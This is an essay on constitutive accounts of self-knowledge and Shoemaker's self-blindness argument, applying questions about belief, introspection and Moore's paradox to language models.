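# Can a rational AI be ignorant of its own beliefs? Constitutive accounts of self-knowledge and the self-blindness argument

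## Beliefs about one's own beliefs, and what it means to ask this of a machine

Self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, desires, intentions and beliefs. Constitutive accounts of self-knowledge hold that a rational person's belief and her belief that she has it are not two separate states, because one is at least part of the other. The best-known argument for these accounts comes from the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who held that no rational thinker could be "self-blind", meaning able to learn her own beliefs only from the evidence that outsiders use. Shoemaker and his critics had human beings in mind, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce sentences that begin with "I believe". Could such a system reason well about the world and still be ignorant of what it believes?

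A woman sees water on her window and reaches for her umbrella because she believes that it is raining. This is a first-order belief, meaning a belief about the world. If someone asks why she wants the umbrella and she answers that she thinks it is raining, she expresses a second-order belief, meaning a belief about her own belief. The second-order belief is true as long as she believes that it is raining, whatever the weather. If the water comes from a neighbour's sprinkler, she is wrong about the rain but right about what she believes.

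Mistakes of the opposite kind are odder, but they happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother. Her therapist tells her that she doesn't, and Kate believes him. She now has a false belief about her own attitude, and she has also failed to notice the attitude she has.

Philosophers usually claim that self-knowledge has two special features. The woman at the window can find out what she thinks about the weather without watching herself pick up the umbrella, whereas her husband has to see what she does or hear what she says. She is also less likely than he is to get it wrong. Alex Byrne points out in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* that neither feature entails the other. A person might have a private but unreliable way of finding out about her mind. She might also be the best authority on herself for the reason the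 British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave in 1949, that she is always around to observe her own behaviour. Here, "privileged access" means a way of learning about one's own states that outsiders with the same public evidence do not have. Few philosophers today think that such access makes anyone infallible.

### Three accounts of how people know what they believe

The oldest account still under discussion says the mind has something like a sense organ turned inward. John Locke wrote of an "internal Sense", and later philosophers have described a scanner or monitor that takes mental states as input and produces beliefs about them. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave perhaps the simplest version in their book *Mindreading* (2003), in a passage reprinted in a seminar handout from MIT (2015). They picture a person's beliefs as sentences in a box. The monitor copies a sentence, say "it is raining",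 puts "I believe that" in front of it, and places the result back in the box. They thought such a device would be trivial to build.

On this inner-sense account, the first-order belief causes the second-order one but could exist without it, as a tree can exist with nobody looking at it. The link is a causal mechanism, and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong accepted the consequence that one person's inner scanner could in principle be connected to another person's mind.

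Self-interpretation accounts do without the scanner. Peter Carruthers proposes that people have one system for working out what anybody thinks, which evolved for dealing with others and was only later applied to oneself. Krista Lawlor describes a woman, Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds the words "have another" running through her head. She cannot tell from the words alone whether she wants a second child. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she does want one. Katherine reasons much as a friend would, but with more evidence, since a friend cannot hear her inner speech or feel her pleasure. Self-interpretation easily explains cases like Kate's, but it is harder to apply to the woman at the window, who does not seem to be interpreting anything.

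On constitutive accounts, a rational person who believes that it is raining needs no further process, such as detection or inference, to believe that she believes it. Similarly, a scarlet scarf needs no further process to make it red, because being red is part of being scarlet.

### What "constitutive" can mean

This differs from the view, often associated with Descartes, that the mind is wholly transparent to itself. Shoemaker (1996), in *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II*, treats that view as one extreme and the independence that the inner-sense account assumes as the other, and endorses neither. The views between them take several forms.

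The simplest constitutive account is identity. Boyle (2011), in *Transparent Self-Knowledge*, denies that being in a mental state and believing oneself to be in it are "two distinct psychological conditions". On his view, "she believes it is raining" and "she believes that she believes it" describe two aspects of one state. In his later work, Boyle calls the awareness built into such a state tacit. This makes explicit reflection on one's own mind a further accomplishment, as Johannes Roessler puts it in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*.

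In a 2009 paper, Shoemaker holds that the second-order belief contains the first-order one. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), another handout from the same seminar, states the view briefly. Someone who believes that it is raining tends to reason and act on that assumption. If she is also rational and grasps the concept of belief, these ingredients together are her second-order belief that she believes it is raining. The second-order belief therefore cannot outlive the first-order belief, which is one of its parts, so nobody can falsely believe that she believes something. Shoemaker has to say that people who seem to do this really hold two contradictory beliefs.

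In *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012), the later book version of that paper, he also limits the claim to "available" beliefs, which a person is ready to assent to, use as premises and act on. A person may have no second-order belief about a belief that isn't available. A person can also mistakenly think that they lack a belief they have.

In 1994, Shoemaker made an earlier proposal about what physically underlies the two beliefs. As a functionalist, he held that what makes a state a belief is what causes it and what it causes in turn. Functionalists call the physical state that plays this causal role the realiser. Its core is the particular brain state that plays the role, and the total realiser also includes the surrounding machinery that this brain state needs in order to play it. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, finds two suggestions in Shoemaker's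 text. Either the two beliefs have different cores and their total realisers overlap, or they share a core and the total realiser of the first-order belief is a proper part of the total realiser of the second-order one. The second suggestion looks like the physical counterpart of the containment view.

Crispin Wright, a British philosopher, also uses the word "constitutive", but for a different kind of claim. He starts from how people treat what others say about their own minds. If someone says "I believe it's raining" and another person replies "no, you don't", the second person has ordinarily misunderstood how such talk works. Wright takes it as a basic fact that people believe something if and only if they believe that they do, and he holds that no hidden structure in the two states explains this. As Parrott notes, a bare "if and only if" could hold between two separate states. Wright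 can therefore leave open the question that divides Boyle and Shoemaker from defenders of inner sense.

### The distinct existence thesis

That question needs an exact statement, and Parrott supplies one by writing down what constitutive theorists deny. He calls it the distinct existence thesis, after a phrase of David Hume's. Applied to the rain, it has two clauses:

(i) It is no part of what it is to believe that it is raining that one believes that one believes it.

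(ii) It is no part of what it is to believe that one believes it is raining that one does believe it is raining.

Anyone who rejects either clause rejects the thesis. Rejecting clause (i) rules out ignorance of one's beliefs, because it implies that, necessarily, anyone who believes it is raining also believes that she believes it. Rejecting clause (ii) rules out error about one's beliefs. Boyle's identity view conflicts with both clauses. Shoemaker's containment view conflicts directly with clause (ii), but it excludes ignorance only in those who are rational and have the concept of belief. A dog, for example, can believe that it is raining without having any beliefs about its beliefs.

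Parrott thinks the thesis has common sense on its side. People do seem to be ignorant of some of their beliefs and mistaken about others. One can also imagine a person who believes something without believing that she does, but not a scarlet thing that isn't red. He rightly regards neither point as decisive. A constitutive theorist can treat the awkward cases as departures from normal conditions, or leave them outside the theory, as Shoemaker does with beliefs that are not available.

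On the other side, much of the support for constitutive accounts comes from Moorean sentences, named after the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. These have the form "p, but I don't believe that p", as in "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". Such a sentence can be true, since it may be raining when the speaker doesn't believe it is, but asserting it is absurd.

### Part of what belief is, or required by rationality

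Even if every rational thinker who has the concept of belief necessarily knows what she believes, it does not follow that the knowledge is part of the belief. Jeff Speaks shows why with a comparison in the University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004). Necessarily, any human being who is short-lived by our standards lives for less than 120 years. We learn nothing about human nature from this, because the necessity comes from the words "short-lived". The necessity in Shoemaker's claim might likewise come from the words "rational" and "has the concept of belief". In that case, self-knowledge would come from the thinker's other abilities, and belief itself could still be independent of it.

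Parrott holds roughly this view. He grants, for the sake of argument, that no rational thinker could be self-blind. He explains this by what rational thinkers are like, and he keeps the distinct existence thesis.

"Required by rationality" can also mean something weaker. Rationality requires people not to contradict themselves, but people still do. If it similarly requires them to know what they believe, or at least not to be wrong about it, then a thinker who breaks this requirement is possible, though open to criticism.

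The difference matters a good deal when the thinker is a machine. A program might pass every other test for believing that it is raining, yet have no beliefs about its own beliefs. If second-order belief is part of rational belief, the program does not have a rational belief about the rain. If self-knowledge is part of being a rational thinker, the program may have that belief but is not a rational thinker in the full sense. If there is only a rule that thinkers should know their own beliefs, the program believes and reasons but has broken the rule. No experiment on the program could show which description is right, because all three agree on everything it does.

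### Whether a language model believes anything

All of this assumes that the machine has first-order beliefs. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the old ones using weights, which are numbers fixed during training that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they depend on the text. From the last activations, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is.

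Because models learn from text that people wrote, what they say about themselves is weak evidence about their internal states. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. The model said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this to imitation of human writers. They count a model's self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. So a model's writing "I believe that Paris is in France" doesn't settle whether it believes anything about Paris, let alone about itself.

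In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask what makes a state a belief. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but imagining represents the world too. Belief differs from imagining in having truth as its standard of correctness, so someone who falsely believes they are head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not.

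In pre-training, a model learns to predict how a huge body of text continues. Its internal states do their job if they help with that prediction. A false but simple picture of the world would not count as a failure by this standard if it predicted the text better. So a model with only pre-training, they conclude, has no beliefs.

Most models that people use have gone through further training, called fine-tuning. In one common method, human raters score the model's answers and the developers adjust the weights towards answers that score well. Hofweber and colleagues argue that where raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can then be beliefs. They acknowledge the objection that raters reward what seems true to them, but reply only that similar doubts arise about human perception, which may connect us to how things appear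 rather than how they are.

Another consequence of the argument seems more troublesome. On this argument, training can give a model beliefs if the text was chosen for its truth, but not if the text merely happens to be true. Two models with identical weights could then differ in whether they believe anything, because their makers had different purposes. That may be correct as an account of belief, but nobody could discover the difference by testing the models.

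They do also offer something that one can measure. To find how strongly a model believes p, put the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "sure", "indeed") and of all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence, or strength of belief, is

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent).

If assent gets 60 per cent, dissent 20 per cent and evasive answers the rest, the credence is 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues don't count "I am quite sure that p" as an assent, because it also comments on the model's own state. They measure first-order belief and exclude second-order reports. They acknowledge that the method fails for a model that lies.

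### Predicting a model's choices from one number

Answers to a single question are a narrow basis for attributing a belief. People attribute beliefs to each other because a belief shows up across what someone says, bets and does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models for this consistency, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The cases came from three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

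There were 500 cases in each area and 16 prompts for every case. Three prompts asked for a likelihood, given as a number, on a five-point verbal scale, or as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 combined four levels of risk with three wordings. For example, a model might be told to screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20 per cent, that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or that a bet on the disease wins four points or loses one. Anyone who maximises the expected result should treat the three wordings as the same problem.

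Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They required the chance of a "yes" decision to rise with this number. After fitting the details on other cases, they estimated the number from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest. For instance, they predicted all 13 decisions from the three likelihood reports.

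This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number did not help. The predictions still explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation for wordings and subject areas not used in the fitting. In the best models, the plain numerical estimate alone had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

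Weaker models did much worse. Wording also affected them more, and they often required a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the action as a bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

The study also bears on whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. For two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases per area, had the model reason about each case five separate times, and then drew five probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a model's belief about a case belongs partly to the weights and partly to the particular conversation. If a model has second-order beliefs, they would have to reflect both.

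Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic can accept all of these figures and still deny that the models believe anything. A spreadsheet that calculated a risk score and compared it with a threshold would also pass the test within its own subject. It would lack the models' range, though even the study covered only one-off decisions about yes-or-no matters. The study also didn't test self-knowledge, because none of its 16 prompts was about what the model believed. For example, "Estimate the probability that this patient has chronic kidney disease" is a question about the patient.

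That makes the study a good source for a working definition of belief. From here on, a system believes that p if, over a period such as a conversation, a single underlying state accounts for its answers, inferences and choices on many questions where p matters, and those responses would suit a thinker who took p to be true. The state may be in a brain or in a network's activations, and the definition doesn't depend on consciousness or on what the system's makers intended. Hofweber and colleagues would add a condition about a model's history, but the experiments in later sections mostly concern its behaviour and activations.

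Second-order belief has to meet the same standard. A system believes that it believes p if it answers, reasons and chooses like a thinker who takes this to be a fact about itself. Saying "I believe that p" is only one piece of evidence for this. The definition of first-order belief does not require believers to know what they believe, because that requirement would make a self-blind machine impossible by stipulation.

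## A man who can learn his own beliefs only by watching himself

In a 1988 paper, Shoemaker imagines a man named George who is as intelligent and rational as anyone else and understands what a belief is. George can see that it is raining by looking out of the window. But he can't tell what he believes about the rain the way the woman with the umbrella can. He has to find out as her husband would, by noticing that he has picked up an umbrella or by listening to his own remarks about the weather.

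Parrott quotes Shoemaker's definition of self-blindness. Under that definition, George can entertain the thought that he has a certain belief, but he can become aware that the thought is true only "in a third-person way", such as by watching himself. *Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul, 2015), another handout from the MIT seminar, quotes a passage in which Shoemaker also allows George to study his own brain.

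George's self-blindness is supposed to be like ordinary blindness. A blind woman at a bus stop has normal intelligence and understands what it is for a bus to be there. She can't see the bus, but she can learn that one has come by asking somebody. George must likewise have normal intelligence and understand what a belief is, and lack only the ability to detect his own beliefs by introspection. A dog with no concept of belief doesn't know what it believes either, but we don't need a missing sense to explain that. Kimble, in *Inner Sense and the Broad Perceptual Model*, complains that this restriction takes much of the interest out of the argument. Babies and chimpanzees feel pain without being able to think that they are in pain, and he takes this to be enough to show that pain can exist without introspective knowledge of it.

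The lack also has to be total, so that George can never tell what he thinks or feels without looking for evidence. Kate, whose therapist persuaded her that she doesn't trust her mother, is wrong about one attitude. A wounded soldier may not notice his pain until the battle is over. Neither is self-blind, because both can usually tell what they think and feel without such evidence.

### Why the inner-sense account needs George to be possible

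Shoemaker divides the inner-sense account into two conditions. The causal condition is that a first-order belief causes the second-order belief about it. The independence condition is that the first-order belief could exist without the second-order one, and even without any mechanism for detecting it. If the independence condition holds, a person could be in George's position, with her inner scanner missing but her beliefs, concepts and intelligence unchanged.

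This gives Shoemaker a short argument:

1. If the inner-sense account is true, a self-blind person is possible.
2. A self-blind person is not possible.
3. So the inner-sense account is false.

"Possible" here means free of contradiction. Shoemaker is claiming that the description of George contradicts itself, not predicting that neurologists will never meet such a patient.

Parrott points out that the argument relies only on the independence condition. So even a complete refutation of Shoemaker would only remove one reason to think that our beliefs and our beliefs about them are necessarily connected. It would not establish that the former cause the latter. Parrott thinks George is impossible because of the nature of rational thinkers, and so rejects the first premise.

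### Why nobody would notice anything odd about him

We would expect George to reveal his self-blindness sooner or later. Suppose he sees rain through the window from his armchair, but everything he has done today suggests that he expects to stay dry. He might then be tempted to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is".

Shoemaker replies that George is too rational to say this. George understands what belief is, and anyone who does can see that something is wrong with affirming a thing while denying that one believes it. He will therefore avoid Moorean sentences. Most philosophers would agree that he should, though Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Self-Blindness?* (2008), says he wouldn't insist that uttering one is always irrational, and mentions that Brie Gertler has argued for exceptions.

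According to Shoemaker, even if a friend asks George directly, "Do you believe that it's raining?", he doesn't have to check whether his umbrella is in his hand. To believe something is to take it to be true, and a person who has the concept of belief knows this. George therefore knows that he should answer "yes" exactly when he would answer "yes" to "Is it raining?", so he looks out of the window and says yes. Other people do the same. Philosophers call this feature of belief transparency, meaning that one can answer "do I believe p?" by answering "is p true?"

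People also say "I believe" when nobody has asked. In Parrott's example, someone with only a hunch about where some lost keys are says "I believe the keys are in my office", which is a guarded way of talking about the keys. George knows how the phrase works and can use it for the same purpose.

Shoemaker has a further argument from action, set out in the University of Notre Dame guide. Suppose George believes that the chemist closes at six. He will use this in his reasoning and leave the house at half past five. He knows that someone who acts on that assumption acts just like someone who believes it. He also knows that people can help him better if they know what he is likely to do. So it will sometimes suit his plans to tell them "I believe the chemist closes at six".

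In the same 1988 paper, Shoemaker argues that cooperation depends on first-person access, which suggests that working closely with other people would expose George. If he had to work out his beliefs from his own behaviour, his partners would usually do better to watch him than to wait for his report. Fricke (2012), in *Racionalidad y autoconocimiento en Shoemaker*, isn't persuaded. He imagines two people baking. One says that the bread has to go into the oven, because the clock shows that thirty minutes have passed. The other says not yet, because that clock is wrong and the one in the next room shows only fifteen. They can settle the matter without mentioning their beliefs. And if George did report on himself, he would have far more observations to go on than his partners have, which was Ryle's point about self-knowledge in general.

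Fricke means this as a criticism of Shoemaker, but it also helps the argument about George. If George can bake bread with a friend by talking about clocks, baking won't reveal anything wrong with him.

The argument works best for beliefs. MIT's handout on rationalism raises the question of whether desires and intentions have equivalents of the Moorean sentence that George would know to avoid. "I'll be there, but I don't intend to be there" sounds bad enough for George to avoid it. But on a cold morning plenty of people could truthfully say that a run would be the best thing for them and that they don't want one. So George couldn't find out what he wants just by considering what would be best.

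Shoemaker concludes that if George were self-blind about his beliefs, "nothing in his behavior, verbal or otherwise" would reveal it. He then asks how, in that case, we could be sure that everyone isn't self-blind. He finds this absurd and thinks we should give up the supposition that George, as described, is self-blind.

That last step needs a principle linking George's behaviour to his knowledge, because it would be strange but not contradictory if a man lacked first-person access and nobody could ever tell. Shoemaker admits to being tempted by a strong one: if a creature seems in every respect to know its own beliefs and desires, then it does know them. The MIT handout doubts this principle because people sometimes make up accounts of their own minds and the rest of us habitually take their word for it, so it may be rather easy to seem to know one's own mind.

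### The wet cat

Shoemaker considers a case that might reveal George's self-blindness. Suppose all of George's evidence about the weather indicates that it is raining, while all the third-person evidence about George indicates that he doesn't believe it. He knows that he mustn't say "it's raining, but I don't believe it", yet his evidence seems to support exactly that. He will be very puzzled, which will set him apart from normal people.

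Shoemaker answers that there could be no such case. The third-person evidence about what George believes has to include George's own evidence about the weather. If we know that a man has overwhelming evidence of rain and he goes out without an umbrella, we suppose that he couldn't find it, not that he thinks it is dry.

Byrne and Paul test this answer with a story. The cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast was for rain, but George is leaving the house without an umbrella, carrying important papers that the rain will ruin. He has somehow worked out that he dislikes getting wet and doesn't want to ruin the papers. He infers from the cat and the forecast that it is raining, but he infers from his own behaviour that he doesn't believe it is, because that is what he would conclude about anyone else who walked out like this.

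Shoemaker would add the fact that George has the wet cat as evidence of rain, which would undercut the conclusion that George doesn't believe it is raining. Byrne and Paul reply that to have this evidence, George must at least believe that the cat came in wet. So he can add the new fact only if he knows that he believes this, and a self-blind man can't take knowledge of his own beliefs for granted.

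The rebuttal is good, though it may not expose George very often. Anyone who saw him standing in the hall when the cat came in would assume that he had noticed the state it was in, and George can reason the same way about himself. When he can't reason this way, he will still answer "yes" if somebody asks whether he believes it is raining, because he answers such questions by thinking about the rain. He may then add that he can't understand why he left without an umbrella, as forgetful people often do. Unlike them, he also has serious reason to think that he doesn't believe it is raining, but a friend could miss that for years.

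### Does George know his own mind, or only talk as if he did?

The more damaging objections grant Shoemaker everything he claims about George's behaviour. Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. A self-blind person lacks introspective awareness of his beliefs, but he may still know what they are. Kind says that Shoemaker overlooks the third-person evidence available to such a person, and that this evidence can explain why George deals correctly with Moorean sentences.

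When George, who is sincere and rational, tells a friend that it is raining, everyone in the room has excellent evidence that he believes it. George hears himself say it, so he can use the same evidence. If he does, he knows that he believes it is raining, but he is still self-blind because he learned this by observing himself. His behaviour may then match ours because he knows the same kinds of facts about himself that we know about ourselves.

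Byrne and Paul are less willing to credit George with self-knowledge. They ask why Shoemaker hasn't simply described a strategy for faking it. George has noticed which sentences sound absurd and which answers people expect, and he has adjusted what he says, but it is unclear why this should make him any less self-blind.

Both objections invite the mistaken charge that Shoemaker is a behaviourist, someone who thinks that having a mental state is just a matter of how one behaves. As a functionalist, he also cares about what causes the behaviour. In Parrott's account of his reply, Shoemaker claims that George, simply by being rational, can get from what he takes to be true to the actions that make sense in the light of it, which will often include saying what he believes. Shoemaker can't be claiming that a certain pattern of speech amounts to self-knowledge, because George could lie about his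 beliefs or not care whether anyone knows them. When other people do these things, we explain their behaviour by saying that they know what they believe. In George's case, first-order beliefs, intelligence, rationality and the concept of belief are enough to explain it. Shoemaker infers that nobody needs anything more to have second-order beliefs.

Whether the reply works depends on what George does with his answers. If he says "I believe it's raining" only because he knows it is the expected response, he is faking. But suppose he reasons from the fact that he believes something: "I believe the chemist closes at six and Anna believes it closes at seven, so one of us is wrong, and I was wrong about the bakery last week." He then rings the shop. By reasoning and acting in this way, he meets the working standard for a second-order belief, and it is hard to say what he would be faking.

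He also seems to have learned it in a way no one else could. George found out what he believes by thinking about the chemist's opening hours. If Anna did the same, she would learn only when the chemist closes, or what she herself believes about it. So if transparency gives George knowledge of his beliefs, it gives him privileged access to them, and he was never self-blind. That is Shoemaker's conclusion, but it supports a constitutive account less than he hoped. George had a belief about the chemist, and then took a further step to form a belief about himself. The argument doesn't rule out his having the first belief without ever taking that step.

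Kimble reaches a related conclusion by distinguishing two senses of "awareness of a belief." A person may have the belief available for use in reasoning and in deciding what to say. Or she may monitor it, as when someone planning a Christmas trip to Chicago stops to ask herself how much she wants to go in such bad weather. Kimble grants that Shoemaker has tied rational belief to the first kind of awareness, but he thinks monitoring is a separate activity that could still work as the inner-sense account describes. He adds that if availability counted as introspection, everyone would be introspecting thousands of beliefs at every moment, including beliefs about the height of the Sears Tower. Shoemaker could reply that a standing second-order belief isn't an act of introspection. This seems right, but it leaves the act itself unexplained, so a defender of inner sense can still offer an account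 of it.

### Would evolution have bothered with an inner sense?

Even if George does know his own mind, he may not know it as we do. Byrne and Paul compare him with people with red-green colour blindness, who use the words "red" and "green" much as others do but rely on different cues. Most of them don't realise they're colour-blind until they take a special test, and nobody had discovered the condition before 1798. If these people learned to pass the tests, it wouldn't follow that normal colour vision doesn't exist. Similarly, we might have an inner sense and keep George's kind of reasoning as a backup.

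Shoemaker says he doesn't think people regularly go through George's reasoning. He describes it to show how little one needs to assume to explain what people do. On one reading, from the Notre Dame guide, his point is about evolution. If creatures with first-order beliefs and normal rationality would already behave just as we do, an inner sense would be redundant, and it would be bizarre for evolution to have given us one.

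This argument is respectable but much weaker than the one Shoemaker began with. It makes it unlikely that humans have an inner sense, but he set out to prove that self-blindness is incoherent. In the guide, Speaks says of a similar argument about perceptual experience that asking why a creature would have a feature counts for little when the question is whether such a creature is conceivable.

An inner sense may not be redundant either. George is a sophisticated reasoner, and a simple scanner might do the same job faster, or do it for less clever creatures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection*, William Lycan defends a version of Armstrong's scanner. He thinks that creatures with sensory, cognitive and motor systems as complex as ours need to monitor them internally, and that introspection is therefore no accident. If he is right, there was an evolutionary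 reason for the monitor to develop, regardless of what George can do without one.

### The view that we are all like George

Shoemaker asked whether self-blindness might be the normal human condition, and thought the answer was obviously no. Peter Carruthers and the psychologist Alison Gopnik have defended views on which our normal condition is fairly close to self-blindness, at least for attitudes such as beliefs and desires.

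In 1993, Gopnik cited evidence that very young children make the same sorts of mistakes about their own psychological states as about other people's, which would be surprising if they could look directly into their own minds and had to guess only about others'. She concluded that children build a theory of how minds work and apply it to themselves as well as to others. In her view, we feel that we know our own minds directly, but we know them through this theory. In 1996, Carruthers agreed that we rely on such a theory but denied that we have to draw inferences from it. He compared self-knowledge to the skill of a physicist who knows enough to see at once that a substance is giving off electrons. He later adopted the self-interpretation account.

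Adults make mistakes of this kind too. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people which of four pairs of stockings was of the highest quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and those asked about it denied that it had played any part.

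<br>

The stockings experiment gives little support to the claim that we are self-blind, however. People were wrong about why they chose as they did, but the experiment gave no reason to think they were wrong about which pair they judged to be the best. Katherine isn't quite self-blind either, because she worked out whether she wanted a second child from her inner speech and feelings, which her friends can't observe. Like George, though, she has no direct access to the attitude itself.

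Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich press this point against Gopnik. They argue that any such theory has to explain what special information we have about ourselves, and that her suggestion that we detect some vague internal activity, a "Cartesian buzz", explains little. Nichols also argues that children become able to attribute knowledge and ignorance to themselves and to others at different ages. If a single theory served for both, the two abilities should develop together. Georges Rey, replying to Gopnik and Carruthers, argues that we are not all self-blind and defends a modest form of introspection.

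Schwitzgebel is more sympathetic than most to the idea that people are bad at introspection, but he knows of no clear clinical case of a person who can tell what she believes only by noticing how she behaves. One of his readers suggests that we are regularly unaware of our own beliefs, and that a therapist may see what we believe long before we do. Schwitzgebel agrees that this is common, but he thinks self-blindness would be a persistent inability rather than a series of lapses. He finds it puzzling that the lapses are so common when there is no compelling evidence of the inability.

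He gives different explanations for pain and for belief. He can imagine someone who feels pain, winces and says "ow!", yet has no introspective knowledge of the pain. But he doubts that a real nervous system would stay like that for long. It would begin to detect the impulse to say "ow!", and the person would use that impulse to judge that they were in pain, even when they kept quiet. This shortcut would closely resemble introspection and might even become it.

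On belief, he leans towards Shoemaker. Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means being prone to act and react in ways that fit the belief, including saying that one has it without first observing one's own behaviour. A person who had the concept of belief but could never do this would be defective as a believer, and not only as an observer of her beliefs. But George would still have nearly all the other dispositions that go with believing it is raining, such as reaching for umbrellas and warning his friends. On a view like this he could be an imperfect believer, so the view does not give Shoemaker the conclusion that George is impossible.

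### If George were a program

Now suppose George is a language model. It gives sensible answers about the weather and never produces a Moorean sentence. It says it believes whatever it has just asserted, and it puts "I believe" before its guesses. If Shoemaker's argument applies, the model knows what it believes.

But the argument depended on George talking as we do because he had worked out what to say from his understanding of belief. A language model can learn to talk this way more easily. The people who wrote its training text had ordinary knowledge of their own minds, so their sentences already have "I believe" in the right places. A system that learns to continue such text will tend to put the words in the same places, whether or not it understands them. Gemini's claim to have read its elephant poem aloud probably came about like this, and "I believe that it's raining" could too. Byrne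 and Paul's suspicion of faking is therefore more serious for the program than for George, because the program could pick up this way of talking from the text without the strategy that George would have to invent.

The evolutionary argument also turns out differently for a model. A model that can copy human self-reports doesn't need an inner sense, so there is less reason to expect that training has produced one. But it doesn't need George's reasoning either. A human without an inner sense was supposed to still have self-knowledge, as part of being rational, whereas a model without one might only produce the words of a self-report.

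A network in training is very plastic, so it could form the kind of shortcut Schwitzgebel describes, linking its internal states to its reports about itself, if the two were correlated. In pre-training, though, the "I" in the text refers to somebody else. When a writer says that the roads are flooded and goes on "so I believe the match is off", a model will predict the sentence better if it tracks what the writer believes, but tracking its own beliefs doesn't help. Fine-tuning could in principle turn this skill on the model itself, but human raters don't see the activations when they score an answer, so they can reward only what sounds right.

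Ordinary conversation won't settle whether a model works like George or merely echoes the people it learned from, because both kinds of model would say the same things. They would answer differently if they believed something that hardly any human writer believes. Suppose a model's developers altered its weights so that it took Lyon to be the capital of France, and that this governed its travel advice and its bets as well as its answers. If someone then asked whether it believed that Paris was the capital, a model that works like George would consider the question about France and say no. A model that had only learned what people tend to say about their beliefs would say yes.

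## An exam question that a rational person should leave unmarked

The only claim about Moorean sentences that Shoemaker needed for his argument about George was that a rational person can see something wrong with asserting them. Many philosophers go further and think that a person who sincerely says "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is" breaks a rule of rationality that requires people to know what they believe. If there is such a rule, George can't be both fully rational and ignorant of his beliefs, and it hardly matters whether his behaviour would reveal his ignorance.

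### What is wrong with saying it

Moore's own example was "I went to the pictures last Tuesday but I don't believe that I did". It sounds absurd, which is puzzling because it may well be true of someone with a poor memory. Moore suggested that by asserting that he went, the speaker implies that he believes it, and then denies what he implied. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who named the paradox after Moore, thought that people who say "I believe it's raining" are ordinarily talking about the rain. On that view, Moore's other example, "I believe that he has gone out, but he has not", is close to a plain contradiction. Declan Smithies objects in *Belief and Self-Knowledge* that each explanation fits only one of the two examples well.

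In *Moore's Paradoxes and Iterated Belief*, Williams (2007) notes that people who assert something usually want their hearers to think they are sincere and right. Suppose the woman with the umbrella tells her husband that it is raining but that she doesn't believe it. If he thinks she is sincere, he must think she believes it is raining, but if he thinks she is right, he must think she doesn't. He can't think she is both without contradicting himself, and she ought to be able to see that.

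These explanations all concern speech, but someone who silently thinks "it's raining, but I don't believe it is" seems just as confused. In *Moore's paradox and self-knowledge*, Shoemaker (1995) therefore started with belief. He thought that an explanation of why nobody can coherently believe such a thing would also explain why nobody can coherently assert it.

According to Williams, the problem with the belief is that anyone who holds it also believes the first half of the sentence, that it is raining, and believing this makes the second half false. The sentence may be true of someone before she believes it, but it can't be true while she does.

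Smithies shows that this isn't quite enough. Suppose Moore has lost his memory and no longer knows who he is. He has good reason to think that a man called Moore doesn't believe it is raining, and he can see the rain. He concludes that it is raining but Moore doesn't believe it. Since he is Moore, he makes this belief false by holding it, but the belief isn't irrational. To see the mistake, he would have to know that the belief was Moore's. Smithies argues that the rest of us, likewise, must be able to tell that we hold a Moorean belief in order to see that it is false. So in his view, we can't explain what is wrong with the belief unless we assume that rational people know what they believe.

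### Three rules that rationality might impose

David Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, considers three versions of the rule. Applied to the rain, from the strongest to the weakest, they are:

1. If you believe that it is raining, know that you believe it.
2. If you believe that it is raining, believe that you believe it.
3. If you believe that it is raining, do not believe that you don't believe it.

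Someone who believes it is raining but has never thought about her own beliefs breaks the first two rules but follows the third. Even the third rule would make beliefs about one's own beliefs unusual. A clever enough hoax could make a perfectly rational person believe almost any falsehood about the weather, but if the third rule holds, no hoax could make her think that she lacks a belief she has.

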